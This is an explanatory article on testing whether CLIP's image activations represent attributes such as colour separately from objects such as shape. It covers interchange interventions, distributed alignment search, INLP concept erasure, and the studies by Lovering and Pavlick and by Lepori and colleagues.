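# Testing whether CLIP's image activations keep attributes and objects separate

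## CLIP's image activations and what it means for attributes and objects to be separable

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) is a 2021 OpenAI model that scores how well an image and a piece of text match. One neural network turns the image into a vector (a list of numbers), and another does the same for the text. The score measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. People use CLIP to sort images into categories without training a new classifier, and developers have built its vectors into systems that segment and generate images.

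CLIP's image network computes many intermediate values, called activations, between the pixels and the final vector. Researchers can read these activations, and can also change some of them during a run to see how the score changes. A picture of a red cube shows an object (a cube) with an attribute (red). CLIP may represent the two separately, so that an edit could turn red into blue and leave the cube unchanged. Or it may represent them as a single fact, "red cube", with no part that stands for red by itself. Both arrangements can produce the same scores on ordinary images, so the scores alone don't show which one CLIP uses. In the simplest experiments, the images show coloured shapes, and the shape counts as the object.

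### From patches to an embedding

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. To cover a wide range of things, they searched for texts containing any of 500,000 words and phrases, and took up to 20,000 pairs for each. Each training batch contains N pairs, which gives N × N possible pairings of an image with a text, of which N are correct. Training raises the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between the image's vector and the text's vector) of the N correct pairings and lowers it for the N² − N incorrect ones. The loss treats each image as a multiple-choice question whose options are all the texts in the batch, does the same for each text with all the images, and averages the two. The batches contained 32,768 pairs, so each question had one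 correct option and 32,767 wrong ones.

This objective rewards any image vector that lies closer to the right caption than to the wrong ones, however the vector represents colour and shape. The vector could have a "red" part and a "cube" part, or it could have a single slot reserved for red cubes, provided there are enough slots for the other combinations.

To use CLIP as a classifier, one writes a caption for each candidate class, such as "an image of a Chihuahua", and picks the caption with the highest score. Most of the experiments on released CLIP use this method or a close variant to get the model's answer.

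Radford and colleagues built eight versions of CLIP's image encoder, five of them convolutional networks and three of them vision transformers. The transformers matter most here. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced their design.

1. The encoder cuts the image into equal squares, called patches. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with patches 32 pixels wide gives 49 of them.
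2. A linear map turns each patch into a vector (768 numbers long in the "Base" size, 1,024 in "Large"), and the encoder adds a second vector that marks the patch's position. The result is a patch token.
3. One more vector, the class token, joins the sequence. It starts out the same for every image.
4. The tokens pass through a stack of layers, 12 in Base and 24 in Large. In each layer an attention step lets every token draw information from all the others, through 12 or 16 attention heads working side by side. Then a small two-layer network processes each token on its own. Its hidden units are what researchers usually mean by neurons: 3,072 per layer in Base and 4,096 in Large.
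5. Both steps add their result to what the token already holds. Nothing overwrites the earlier content outright.
6. After the last layer, a linear map turns the class token into the embedding, the vector that CLIP compares with the text vector.

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) point out in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* that one can unroll the additions in step 5 and write the embedding as a sum, with one term for every attention head and one for every small network (leaving aside a rescaling step, which they treat separately). This makes it meaningful to remove or replace a single term.

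A researcher can edit CLIP's image activations at five places: the patch tokens, the attention heads, the neurons, the class token and the final embedding. Editing patch tokens can target one region of the image, but edits made after the last layer have no effect on CLIP's score, because the embedding is computed from the class token alone. Attention heads and neurons are finer targets. The Base model has 144 heads and 36,864 neurons, and the Large model has 384 heads and 98,304 neurons. The class token starts with no information about the image and ends with everything CLIP's score will use, so an edit to it means different things at different layers. An edit to the embedding acts directly on the score, with no later layer to change it. Only the embedding's direction matters, because cosine similarity ignores length.

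Experiments also differ in which model they edit. Some researchers edit CLIP as released. Others first fine-tune it, which means training it further on a particular task, and this can rearrange the activations being studied. Others work on generative vision-language models, in which a language model takes in activations from an image encoder and writes an answer. Such a model can use information that never reaches CLIP's own score. A result about one of these three kinds of model is weak evidence about the other two.

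### Decodable, separable, bound

The claim that CLIP "represents" colour can mean three things. Colour is decodable from some activations if a classifier can predict it from them. It is separable from shape if some edit to those activations changes the model's use of colour but not its use of shape, whatever the colours and shapes involved. It is bound to the right object if, given a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere, the model matches red to the cube and blue to the sphere. A model could meet the first two conditions without meeting the third. For example, a list of the colours and shapes present would not distinguish that picture from one of a blue cube and a red sphere. Binding only arises when a picture contains several objects, so it is covered in "Images with several objects".

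Decodability is tested with a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict a property from a model's activations while the model itself stays fixed. Radford and colleagues used linear probes to evaluate CLIP's image vectors against those of other models. The probes are deliberately linear because a simple probe measures how easily information about a property can be extracted from the activations. A sufficiently powerful probe would measure only how much of that information the activations contain, as Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) note in *RAVEL*.

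In either case the probe is external to CLIP, so it shows that colour can be recovered from the activations, but not whether CLIP's later computation recovers it. For example, suppose the embedding holds colour along one direction, with red images at +1 and blue ones at −1, and every text vector is perpendicular to that direction. A probe could then read the colour perfectly. But CLIP's score is the dot product of the image and text vectors divided by their lengths, and flipping the image vector's sign along the colour direction changes neither the dot product nor the lengths. Each caption, "red" or "blue", would therefore get the same score before and after the flip.

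Probes are still useful for choosing what to test. Because a large network has an astronomical number of places to look, an explanatory post from the Stanford AI Lab recommends using probes to narrow down the candidates and then testing those by intervention.

### Swapping part of an activation

The main intervention in this literature copies activations from one run of a network into another. The Stanford post explains it with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose we suspect that a certain hidden unit holds the sum of the first two. When the input is 1, 3 and 5, that sum is 4 and the network outputs 9. When the input is 4, 5 and 6, the sum of the first two is 9. We then run the network on the first input again, but set the unit to its value from the second run. If the guess is right, the network should output 9 + 5 = 14, which neither input produces by itself.

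The same procedure, an interchange intervention, carries over to images. To test for a separate colour in CLIP:

1. Run the encoder on a base image, say a red cube, and record the activation h_base at the chosen place.
2. Run it on a source image, say a blue sphere, and record h_source at the same place.
3. Build a new activation that takes its colour part from the source and all the rest from the base.
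4. Put it into the base run and let the remaining layers finish.
5. See which caption scores highest. If colour is separable from shape at that place, and the edit has caught the colour part, the answer is "blue cube".

Step 3 is where the hypothesis enters, as a formula:

h_new = h_base + P(h_source − h_base)

P is a projection onto a subspace, a set of directions in activation space that supposedly carries colour. The bracket is the difference between the two activations. P keeps only the part of that difference that lies in the subspace, and the formula adds this part to the base activation. If P is zero, the base activation stays the same, and if P is the identity, the source activation replaces it entirely. *ReFT* (2024), a paper on adapting language models, writes P as RᵀR, where the rows of the matrix R are perpendicular directions of length one and the number of rows is the dimension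 of the swapped subspace. The same formula works for vision because image and text transformers have the same kind of internal vectors. *Representation Finetuning for Continual Learning* (2026) uses it in that form as the starting point for adapting a vision transformer.

We swap a subspace rather than a few units because a model can spread one property over many units and use each unit for many properties. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with a small network that answers "true" if both its inputs are 1. Its two hidden units are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so each unit mixes both inputs, and the network answers "true" when the units add up to more than 1.8. On the base input (0, 1) the units are −0.34 and 0.94, and on the source input (1, 1) they are 0.60 and 1.28. Copying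 the first input's value from source to base should give (1, 1) and the answer "true". Copying the first unit instead gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the network answers "false". Copying along the rotated direction gives 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88, and the network answers "true". The network does keep the two inputs separate, but along directions at an angle to the units. One failed swap therefore proves little about whether a model keeps two properties separate, because another choice of P might succeed. Distributed alignment search (DAS), introduced in the same paper, looks for a good P by adjusting the subspace until swaps have the wanted effect. The section "Swapping colour and shape inside CLIP with a learned subspace" discusses this method.

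Cruder edits set activations to zero or add noise. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) repeats the usual argument for copying from a real image, which is that the edited part only takes values that some real input would give it. This is a good argument when the edit replaces a whole component, but it is weaker when P swaps a few directions and keeps the others, because no real image may produce that combination even though each part comes from one.

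### Cause and isolation

An edit meant to change only colour can fail by leaving the colour unchanged or by also changing the shape. Huang and colleagues score these two failures separately. Their benchmark, RAVEL, tests a language model, Llama2-7B, on facts about cities, people, verbs, objects and occupations. For example, one edit replaces the part of the activation for Paris thought to encode the continent with the same part of the activation for Tokyo. The model should then complete "Paris is in the continent of" with "Asia", but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French".

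The cause score is the share of edits after which the output shows the source's value for the targeted property. The isolation score is the share of edits after which the output still shows the base's value for a property that should not have changed, averaged over all such properties. RAVEL reports the mean of the two, and *SAEBench* (2025) uses the same two scores to evaluate sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as sums of learned features.

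With CLIP, one run can supply both the cause score and the isolation score. Suppose the base image shows a red cube, the source image shows a blue sphere, and CLIP chooses among four captions that combine these colors and shapes. If it chooses "blue cube" after the color edit, the edit succeeds on both scores. "Blue sphere" is a success for cause but a failure for isolation, and "red cube" is the reverse.

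The mean of the cause and isolation scores is 0.5 for two kinds of useless edit. Leaving the activation unchanged gives a cause score of 0 and an isolation score of 1, and replacing all of it ideally gives 1 and 0. A mean of 0.6 is therefore less impressive than it looks, so both scores should be reported. A stricter measure is interchange intervention accuracy, which Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) define in *Causal Abstraction* as the proportion of swaps after which the network's output matches that of the hypothesized simple model. In the example, only "blue cube" would count as a match. This accuracy can never exceed the lower of the cause and isolation scores, and it can be far below both. If half the edits do nothing and the other half bring in the entire source activation, both scores are 0.5 and the accuracy is 0.

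RAVEL also gives evidence on how closely a probe's directions match those a model uses. Huang and colleagues compared several ways of choosing what to swap, and scored each on cities and other entities that were not in its training data.

| What they swapped | Mean of cause and isolation |
|---|---|
| The whole activation | 40.5% |
| A subspace found by training a probe | 48.8% |
| A subspace learned from swaps, aiming at cause only (DAS) | 56.5% |
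| A subspace learned from swaps, aiming at cause and isolation | 60.1% |

The probe's subspace scores higher than replacing the whole activation but lower than both subspaces found through interventions. As the swapped part grew from about 1% of the dimensions to about half, cause generally rose and isolation fell, so a cause score is hard to interpret without the size of the subspace. Every method that learned from labels had trouble separating some pairs of attributes. Editing a city's country tended to change its language as well, and latitude moved with longitude, while language and continent could be separated. For the country attribute, isolation rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16. These results come from one language model. The same scores can be used for CLIP, where separability may also vary with the pair of properties and with the layer, but the results don't predict whether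 CLIP separates colour and shape.

### Two codes for colour and shape

Two properties can both be easy to read from activations without being separable. Two small codes illustrate this. Let colour be +1 for red and −1 for blue, and let shape be +1 for a cube and −1 for a sphere.

In an additive code, the activation is colour times one direction plus shape times another direction at right angles to it. With one unit for colour and one for shape, a red cube is (1, 1) and a blue sphere is (−1, −1). If P projects onto the colour direction, using it to swap the blue sphere's colour into the red cube gives (−1, 1), the activation of a blue cube. The swap gives the correct activation for every choice of base and source because the component along the colour direction doesn't depend on shape.

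A code can also have four units, one for each colour-shape pair. The unit for the pair in the picture is 1 and the rest are 0. If the units are ordered red cube (+1, +1), red sphere (+1, −1), blue cube (−1, +1), blue sphere (−1, −1), a red cube is coded as (1, 0, 0, 0). Colour is linearly decodable because the sum of the first two units minus the sum of the last two is always +1 for red and −1 for blue. Shape is linearly decodable in the same way, using the sum of the first and third units minus the sum of the second and fourth.

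Each of these recipes is a direction in the four-dimensional space. Colour is (1, 1, −1, −1) and shape is (1, −1, 1, −1). Multiply them unit by unit and a further direction appears, (1, −1, −1, 1), the interaction. It is perpendicular to both and records whether colour and shape have the same sign. Any activation in this code is then

h = ¼ [(1, 1, 1, 1) + colour · (1, 1, −1, −1) + shape · (1, −1, 1, −1) + colour · shape · (1, −1, −1, 1)]

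Suppose we edit the red cube's activation by replacing only its component along the colour direction with that of a blue image. The colour term changes sign, but the interaction term does not, although it should. The four units become 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, which is not the activation of any object. If CLIP's embedding looked like this and each of the four captions had a text vector along its own unit, "red cube", "blue cube" and "blue sphere" would tie at a similarity of 0.5. A probe would not detect the error, because the colour recipe gives −1 and the shape recipe +1 on the edited activation, just as for a genuine blue cube.

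The obvious repair is to let P cover the interaction direction as well. The table shows what happens with the red cube as base.

| Directions swapped | Source image | Resulting units | Units wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Blue cube or blue sphere | 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| Colour and interaction | Blue cube | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| Colour and interaction | Blue sphere | 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0, 1, 0 |
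| Colour and interaction | Red sphere | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |

The repair works if the source is a blue cube, but fails when the source and base have different shapes. The swap inserts the product of source colour and source shape, but the correct term for the new object is the product of source colour and base shape. The two are equal only if the shapes match. With a red sphere as the source, the edit does damage even though there is no colour to change.

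A better subspace would not help either, because no linear P can get all three of the following colour swaps right. Swapping colour from a red sphere into a red cube must change nothing, so P must send the difference between their activations to zero. Swapping colour from a blue sphere into a red sphere must give a blue sphere, so P must leave the difference between those activations unchanged. Because P is linear, these two requirements together mean that swapping colour from a blue sphere into a red cube moves the activation by "blue sphere minus red sphere". The correct move is "blue cube minus red cube", which is a different vector.

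A test whose source images always share the base's shape would therefore count the four-unit code, and nearly any other code, as separable. If the base is a red cube and the source a blue cube, replacing the entire activation yields a perfect blue cube. Cause and isolation are then both 1, but the result doesn't show whether colour has a part of its own. This illustrates Mueller and colleagues' point that the choice of replacement input largely defines the task a benchmark measures. A fair test of either colour or shape needs source images that differ from the base in both. Such sources don't rule out every false success, as "When a successful edit misleads" explains, but without them an experiment cannot tell an additive code from a code of fixed pairs.

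## An early attempt: unit tests for visual concepts

Lovering and Pavlick (2022) made an early attempt to go beyond probes by deleting properties from image vectors, including CLIP's. In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, they asked whether neural networks can hold concepts of the kind the philosopher Jerry Fodor described. Fodor thought concepts combine like symbols, so "gray car" gets its meaning from "gray" and "car".

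In *Implementing Symbols and Rules with Neural Networks*, a talk that covers this work, Pavlick explains why a model's answers can't show whether it represents attributes and objects separately. Suppose a model trained on blue squares and red circles correctly names a blue circle. It may have separate parts for "blue" and "circle", or the blue circle may just happen to lie between the two training examples in its activation space. A wrong answer is also inconclusive, because a model with separate parts can still misperceive an image or rely too heavily on what was common in training.

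### From Fodor's conditions to four tests

Fodor's 1998 book *Concepts* sets five conditions for concepts: they act as causes and effects in the mind, they apply to things in the world, they are parts of thoughts and of other concepts, people learn many of them, and different people can share them. Lovering and Pavlick leave out learning, since few people doubt that networks learn, and build four tests from the remaining conditions.

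| Test | Fodor's condition | What the researchers change | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | Concepts apply to the world, and people share them | The input image | The predicted label follows the true label |
| Reusability | Concepts are parts of one another | The classes a probe trains on | The probe also works on classes it never trained on |
| Modularity | Concepts are parts of one another | The activations, by deleting one property | Probes lose that property and keep the others |
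| Causality | Concepts act as causes | The activations, by the same deletion | The predicted labels lose that property and keep the others |

They consider the tests necessary for meeting Fodor's criteria, but not sufficient.

### The images, the labels and the encoders

Each image shows shapes in a horizontal, vertical or ring layout. The shapes are rectangles, ovals or polygons, and their edges ("strokes") are clean or fuzzy. That makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 classes, each with a nonsense name and 1,000 training images. A "dax", for example, is horizontal, oval and clean. A "slup" differs from it only in layout and a "blick" only in shape. No class is defined by colour, so stroke is the closest thing here to an attribute like colour. Each class has only one kind of shape with one kind of edge, so the task doesn't test binding.

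Names like "dax" look like ordinary words, but they have exact definitions. According to Stainton and Viger (2000) in *Review Essay*, Fodor held that most words have no definition. In this respect, "dax" works more like the phrase "gray car" than like the word "car".

People found the task hard. In an online study, 150 participants saw three examples of each class. Their majority label was right 63% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. They often confused clean edges with fuzzy ones.

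Lovering and Pavlick tested five image encoders. Two were CLIP's, a vision transformer and a residual network (a type of convolutional network). The third was a residual network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They used these three without further training, so the CLIP results apply to the models as released. The other two, a residual network and a small four-layer convolutional network, started from random weights and were trained only on this task.

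A linear classifier trained on the image encoder's output chose among the 18 names, without using CLIP's text encoder. This limits what the causality test can show about CLIP, because the test measures the behaviour of a classifier that the researchers added. CLIP's own score could depend on different directions in the same vector.

The paper's text gives most numbers for several encoders together, and the values for each encoder appear only in charts, so few results are specific to CLIP.

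### Groundedness and reusability

For the groundedness test, Lovering and Pavlick drew 1,000 sets of positions and sizes and rendered each set in all 18 combinations. For example, two images could differ in shape but match in everything that didn't depend on shape. The models labelled about 98% of the images correctly.

Because this was so easy, the researchers added a misleading clue. They gave each class its own colour in 90%, 99% or 100% of its training images, then tested on images where colour varied independently of class. With 99% of training images in the matching colour, the pretrained encoders (CLIP's two and the ImageNet one) still reached 75%. At 100%, where colour alone could solve the training task, they still classified by shape about half the time. The encoders trained from scratch did worse. Lovering and Pavlick conclude that pretraining biases encoders towards shape over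 colour. This result concerns which property the classifier picks up and doesn't establish how the vector stores either one.

The reusability test trains probes on some classes and tests them on others. In the harder setting, a layout probe trains on only three classes, "dax", "slup" and "surp", which are all clean ovals in different layouts. It is then tested on the same layouts in other classes, such as those made of rectangles. In the easier setting, it trains on 15 classes and is tested on the remaining three. Probes for all five encoders scored above 99% on the classes they had trained on. On new classes, they scored around 75% in the harder setting and higher in the easier one. Guessing would score 33% for layout and shape and 50% for stroke.

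This is evidence against a pure code of fixed combinations, such as the four-unit code for red and blue cubes and spheres described earlier. In that code, a colour probe trained only on cubes would learn nothing about the two sphere units, so it would perform at chance on spheres. An additive code would allow perfect transfer. A score of 75% could come from a mixture of the two codes, or from a probe that relied on an accidental feature of its three training classes.

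### Modularity: delete one property and probe for the rest

The modularity test edits the encoder's output. To delete layout:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict layout from the output vectors.
2. Remove from every vector the part that this classifier uses.
3. Apply the layout, shape and stroke probes to the edited vectors.

The method for steps 1 and 2 is iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a form of concept erasure (see "Erasing an attribute and checking what remains"). It comes from Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*. For a property with two values, the classifier has one weight vector w, and the edit is

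h_new = h − (w · h / w · w) w

Afterwards w · h_new is zero for every image, so this classifier can no longer detect the property. Other classifiers may still detect it along other directions. INLP therefore trains a new classifier on the edited vectors, removes its direction too, and repeats this until no linear classifier does better than chance. Lovering and Pavlick report results after only the first round, reasoning that it removes the property's most salient direction.

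An encoder passes if the probe for the deleted property scores at chance or below and the probes for the other two score above 75%, a threshold that Lovering and Pavlick call arbitrary. All five encoders largely passed. In the harder setting, where they fitted the probes and the deletion on one class per value, deleting one property sometimes damaged the others. For example, removing "vertical" from a class could make "oval" harder to read.

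After layout was deleted, the layout probe for CLIP's vision transformer scored far below chance in the easier setting and slightly above chance in the harder one. If the three layouts are equally common, a probe whose answers are unrelated to layout should be right a third of the time. A probe that scores far below that is still responding to layout, so the deletion changed the information without fully removing it, although Lovering and Pavlick count a score below chance as a success.

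The paper also leaves unclear whether the researchers retrained the layout probe after the deletion. An old probe could fail merely because the deletion removed the direction it relied on. If a newly trained probe also failed, that would be much stronger evidence that the layout information was gone.

### Causality: the same deletion, with the labels as the measure

The causality test keeps the deletion and replaces the probes with the 18-way classifier. If that classifier gets layout from the part that INLP deleted, it should now confuse "dax" with "slup" and still tell "dax" from "blick". Lovering and Pavlick score each predicted name separately on its three properties, so calling a "dax" a "slup" counts as right on shape and stroke and wrong on layout. The model passes if its accuracy is at chance on the deleted property (33% for layout and shape, 50% for stroke) and above 75% on the other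 two.

All five encoders failed, including CLIP's two. After one round of INLP, the predicted names still matched the deleted property far more often than chance, whether the researchers fitted the deletion on few classes or many, and whether or not they tested on those same classes. In the terms used for swaps, one round therefore failed on cause. Many rounds failed on isolation, because accuracy fell for all three properties together.

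Other models shared CLIP's failure and most of its passes. The small networks trained from scratch also passed the tests for reusability and modularity, and pretraining gave a clear advantage only on groundedness. These tests therefore provide little evidence about what CLIP's training on captions contributed.

### Why the causality result stayed open

Lovering and Pavlick suggest that a network may represent both the parts and the combination, with separate symbols for "oval", "horizontal" and "horizontal oval". The label classifier could then use the symbol for the combination without using the other two.

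The four-unit code shows how this would produce both results. Deleting the colour direction, (1, 1, −1, −1), from the red cube's (1, 0, 0, 0) gives (0.75, −0.25, 0.25, 0.25). The colour probe now outputs exactly 0 and the shape probe still outputs 1, so modularity holds perfectly. But a classifier that picks the largest of the four units still answers "red cube", and it still labels the other three objects correctly after the same edit. Retraining the colour probe wouldn't reveal the leftover colour information, since no single linear boundary separates red from blue in the edited vectors. Adding separate units for colour and shape, as the reusability results suggest, doesn't change the outcome as long as the label classifier reads the four combination units.

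Incomplete deletion could produce the same pattern. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that one projection is often not enough, because several directions can each carry part of a property, so the 18-way classifier may have used layout information that the first round missed. Running more rounds doesn't settle this, because INLP can damage the rest of the vector. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compares INLP with a single, better-aimed projection in experiments on gender in word vectors. The single projection made gender about as hard to read linearly and disturbed the other relations between words less than INLP did. The general drop in accuracy that Lovering and Pavlick saw may therefore come from INLP rather than from entanglement in the encoders.

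A third possibility is that the encoder computes "oval" and "horizontal" in its early layers, combines them into "dax", and passes mostly the combination on to the output. Editing the parts at the output would then come too late to affect the name. To investigate, Lovering and Pavlick trained probes for the three properties at several layers, along with a classifier for the full name. The names became readable only after the properties did. For most models, the classifier's accuracy was also close to that of combining the three probes' answers, as the hypothesis predicts.

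The individual errors fitted less well. If the name depends on the parts, an image whose shape the probe misclassifies as "rectangle" should also get the name of a rectangle class. The researchers measured this agreement with normalised mutual information, which runs from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (each answer determines the other). Agreement stayed low until the final layer for most encoders. CLIP's vision transformer was a possible exception, and Pavlick suggests in the talk that a pretrained transformer might do better on causality. But a low value proves little, because when a layer barely distinguishes ovals from rectangles, the probe and the name classifier may both be guessing, and their guesses will often disagree even if they draw on the same weak signal. The layer study also used only probes and made no edits at the earlier layers.

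Lovering and Pavlick claim success on groundedness, reusability and modularity but leave causality open. Every encoder failed the causality test, but they treat the deletion method as part of the system under test, so the failure could lie in the encoder's representation or in the method. They name better ways of deleting a concept as a promising direction for future work. *Beyond the Doors of Perception* (Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2024), co-written by Pavlick, later addressed this gap in fine-tuned CLIP models with DAS (see "Swapping colour and shape inside CLIP with a learned subspace").

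## Swapping colour and shape inside CLIP with a learned subspace

Lovering and Pavlick could not tell whether their causality test failed because of the encoders or because of the deletion method. Lepori and colleagues used swaps instead of deletions. In the early layers of a CLIP model fine-tuned to compare coloured shapes, they could change either an object's colour or its shape without disturbing the other.

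### How distributed alignment search finds a subspace

Distributed alignment search (DAS) starts from a guess about how a network solves its task. Geiger and colleagues write the guess as a causal model, a small program whose intermediate values we can set by hand. For a network that compares two objects, the program might read the colour and shape of each, check whether the colours match and whether the shapes match, and return "same" only if both do. If we set the first object's colour to a new value, we can compute the program's new answer. DAS looks for a subspace of the network's activations where replacing the contents has the same effect on the network's answer.

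1. Freeze the network. From here on only the choice of subspace changes, never the network's weights.
2. Build swap pairs. Each consists of a base image, a source image, the variable to copy (say, colour) and the answer the program gives after the copy.
3. Record h_base and h_source, as for any interchange intervention, and multiply each by a rotation matrix R. A rotation loses no information. It describes the same vector along new axes, which start out random.
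4. Choose which of the rotated coordinates to copy. A mask m holds a 1 for each coordinate to take from the source and a 0 for each one to keep from the base.
5. Swap those coordinates and rotate back:

h_new = Rᵀ [(1 − m) ⊙ R h_base + m ⊙ R h_source]

6. Let the remaining layers finish, and compare the network's answer with the program's. If the network gives the program's answer a probability of p, the loss is −ln p. A p of 0.2 costs 1.61 and a p of 0.9 costs 0.11. Gradient descent adjusts R to lower the loss, and steps 3 to 6 repeat.
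7. Fix R and m, and measure the interchange intervention accuracy (swap accuracy for short) on new pairs.

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The formula is the general swap formula from the introduction, with P = Rᵀ diag(m) R.

For step 4, Geiger and colleagues fixed the number of copied coordinates in advance and tried several values. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), a paper on language models, contrasts this manual search with Boundless DAS, a variant that learns the number during training. When the number is fixed at k, only k rows of R matter, so Mueller and colleagues save computation by learning just those rows.

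The new pairs in step 7 matter because DAS could fit a few thousand training pairs by accident. A rotation in 768 dimensions, the width of CLIP's Base model, has 294,528 adjustable angles. The result tables in the original DAS paper give accuracy on the training pairs, but *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes scoring on new intervention data as part of the method. Lepori and colleagues built their test pairs from images that neither the model nor the search had trained on.

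Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to decide whether two pairs of items are alike, meaning that the items match in both pairs or in neither. Swapping the subspaces that DAS found for the two intermediate judgements was 100% accurate, while swapping individual units reached 73% at most. They then ran DAS on networks with random weights, which perform the task only at chance. DAS did not raise the swap accuracy in small networks, but it did in networks with far more hidden units than inputs, even though these had learned nothing that a subspace could represent. A high score therefore needs controls, and researchers dispute how far a learned subspace reflects what a model ordinarily does (see "When a successful edit misleads").

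### The task

Lepori and colleagues fine-tuned the Base version of CLIP's vision transformer, with patches 16 pixels wide, to judge whether two objects in an image are the same. The objects come in 16 shapes and 16 colours, which gives 256 combinations. Two objects count as the same only if they match in both shape and colour. The training set has 6,400 images, half of them "same" and half "different".

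The images are designed to suit the method and look little like photographs. Each object is about 28 pixels wide on a white background and lies entirely within a block of four patches, so the researchers know which four patch tokens belong to it. Its position within the block varies slightly. Each pixel of a "red" object has red, green and blue values drawn at random from distributions centred on 233, 30 and 90. Two red objects therefore never have identical pixels, so the model can't solve the task by comparing one pixel from each.

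The researchers also fine-tuned CLIP on a harder task, relational match-to-sample, which poses the same problem as Geiger and colleagues' pairs of items. Each image shows two pairs of objects, and the correct answer is "same" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The model must judge each pair and then compare the judgements.

Fine-tuned CLIP was correct on 99.3% of new images in the same-different task and 98.3% in the pairs task. It also reached 93.9% on 1,024 photorealistic renderings of three-dimensional objects on a table, without training on such images.

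### One colour swap

Suppose the base image shows an orange cross and a brown cross. The correct answer is "different", because the colours differ. The source image contains another brown object, and its correct answer is also "different". DAS copies the colour part of the source object's activations into those of the orange cross. If this transfers only colour, the model should now compare two brown crosses and answer "same". Copying the source image's answer would still give "different".

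Other pairs should change the answer in the opposite direction, from "same" to "different". The base image shows two matching objects, the source image shows two matching objects of another colour, and the researchers copy that colour into one of the base objects. They build the shape pairs in the same way.

Each object covers four patch tokens, and the same swap applies to all four. During training, the researchers shuffled the source object's tokens, so the base object's top-right token might receive its colour from the source's bottom-left token. This can only work if each token carries the whole object's colour in the same form. In the final test, each token received its replacement from the matching position in the source object.

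Lepori and colleagues learned the mask together with the rotation. Each mask entry starts between 0 and 1 and gradually moves towards 0 or 1, and a small penalty on the number of copied coordinates favours small subspaces. The researchers ran a separate search for each property at each layer, using sets of 2,000 swap pairs.

Every swap on the same-different task is supposed to change the answer, which affects how to read the score. If the two kinds of pair are equally common and the model is otherwise accurate, colour swaps give these results:

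| What the swap does to the base object | Pairs that should become "same" | Pairs that should become "different" | Swap accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Wrong | Wrong | 0% |
| Scrambles it | Wrong | Right | 50% |
| Replaces it with a source object of another shape | Wrong | Right | 50% |
| Replaces it with a source object of the same shape | Right | Right | 100% |
| Changes its colour only | Right | Right | 100% |

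A score well above 50% therefore requires swaps that turn "different" into "same". These swaps test cause strictly, because the new colour has to match the other object's colour out of 16 possibilities. They test isolation strictly only if the source object has a different shape from the base object, and the written description of the same-different pairs specifies the source object's colour but not its shape. In the pairs task, the source object comes from the other pair in the image, so its shape will usually differ from the base object's, which makes success on that task better evidence that colour and shape are separable.

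### Success in the early layers only

Colour swaps and shape swaps both succeeded in the early layers on both tasks. From layer 5 on (the sixth of twelve, numbered from 0), they did no better than chance, and in places worse. The paper reports the accuracy at each layer only in charts.

This drop probably occurs because the model has already compared the objects by the time the colour is changed in the object's tokens, so it doesn't show that colour and shape merge at layer 5. Lepori and colleagues also measured where each attention head attends. In the first six layers, an object's tokens attend mostly to each other, most strongly at layer 3. Attention between the two objects peaks at layer 6 on the same-different task and at layer 5 on the pairs task. After that, the objects' tokens attend almost entirely to the background, and the researchers suspect that the model has moved its computation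 to a few background tokens. An edit that has no effect scores close to 0% on the same-different task, which would explain results below chance.

Another experiment on the pairs task supports this account. The researchers trained a linear probe to read whether a pair matches, then added the probe's direction for "different" to the tokens of a matching pair. At layer 5 this reliably flipped the model's answer, whatever the pair's colours and shapes, but at deeper layers it did not. So at about the point where swapping colour and shape stops working, the tokens contain information the model can use about whether the objects match.

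On the pairs task, swap accuracy stays near 50% in the deeper layers. Lepori and colleagues suggest that the swap may transfer the source image's overall answer there, which is correct for only about half the pairs.

The layer profile also fits one explanation of Lovering and Pavlick's result, that their edits at the output came too late in the network. But the profile comes from a different task and a fine-tuned model, so it makes that explanation more plausible without confirming it.

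As a control, the researchers copied from the wrong object in the source image. In the example with the crosses, the orange cross would get its colour from the other object in the source image, which isn't brown. If the model spread colour information over all the objects in an image, the choice of object would make little difference, but swaps from the wrong object never beat chance. They can turn "same" into "different", because any mismatched colour does that, but they can't do the reverse. The control shows that the subspace carries information about one particular object, but not that this information is limited to colour, because copying the whole of the wrong object would fail too.

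### Colours and shapes that no image contains

If the colour subspace really holds colour, and the later layers only check whether two colours match, the check should also work for "colours" that are new to the model. Lepori and colleagues tested this by writing new vectors into the learned subspace of both objects at once. In an image whose objects differ only in colour, they gave both objects the same new vector, which should change the answer to "same". In a "same" image, they gave each object a different new vector.

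They made the vectors in four ways:

| How they made the new vector | Result in CLIP |
|---|---|
| Add the subspace contents of two real objects | Most successful |
| Average the contents of two real objects | Somewhat successful |
| Draw each coordinate separately from its usual range | Limited success |
| Draw each coordinate from a standard normal distribution | No success |

All four worked best in layers 2 and 3, if they worked at all. The comparison therefore works for blends of familiar colours and shapes, which a lookup table of the 16 training colours could not handle, but not for arbitrary vectors. Drawing each coordinate separately keeps it in its normal range but destroys the relations between coordinates, so the poor result suggests that the comparison depends on those relations.

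Sums did better than averages, which is odd because the average of two real colours should be more like a colour the model has learned. One possible reason is that a sum is twice the average, so two different sums lie twice as far apart as the corresponding averages and may be easier for the model to distinguish.

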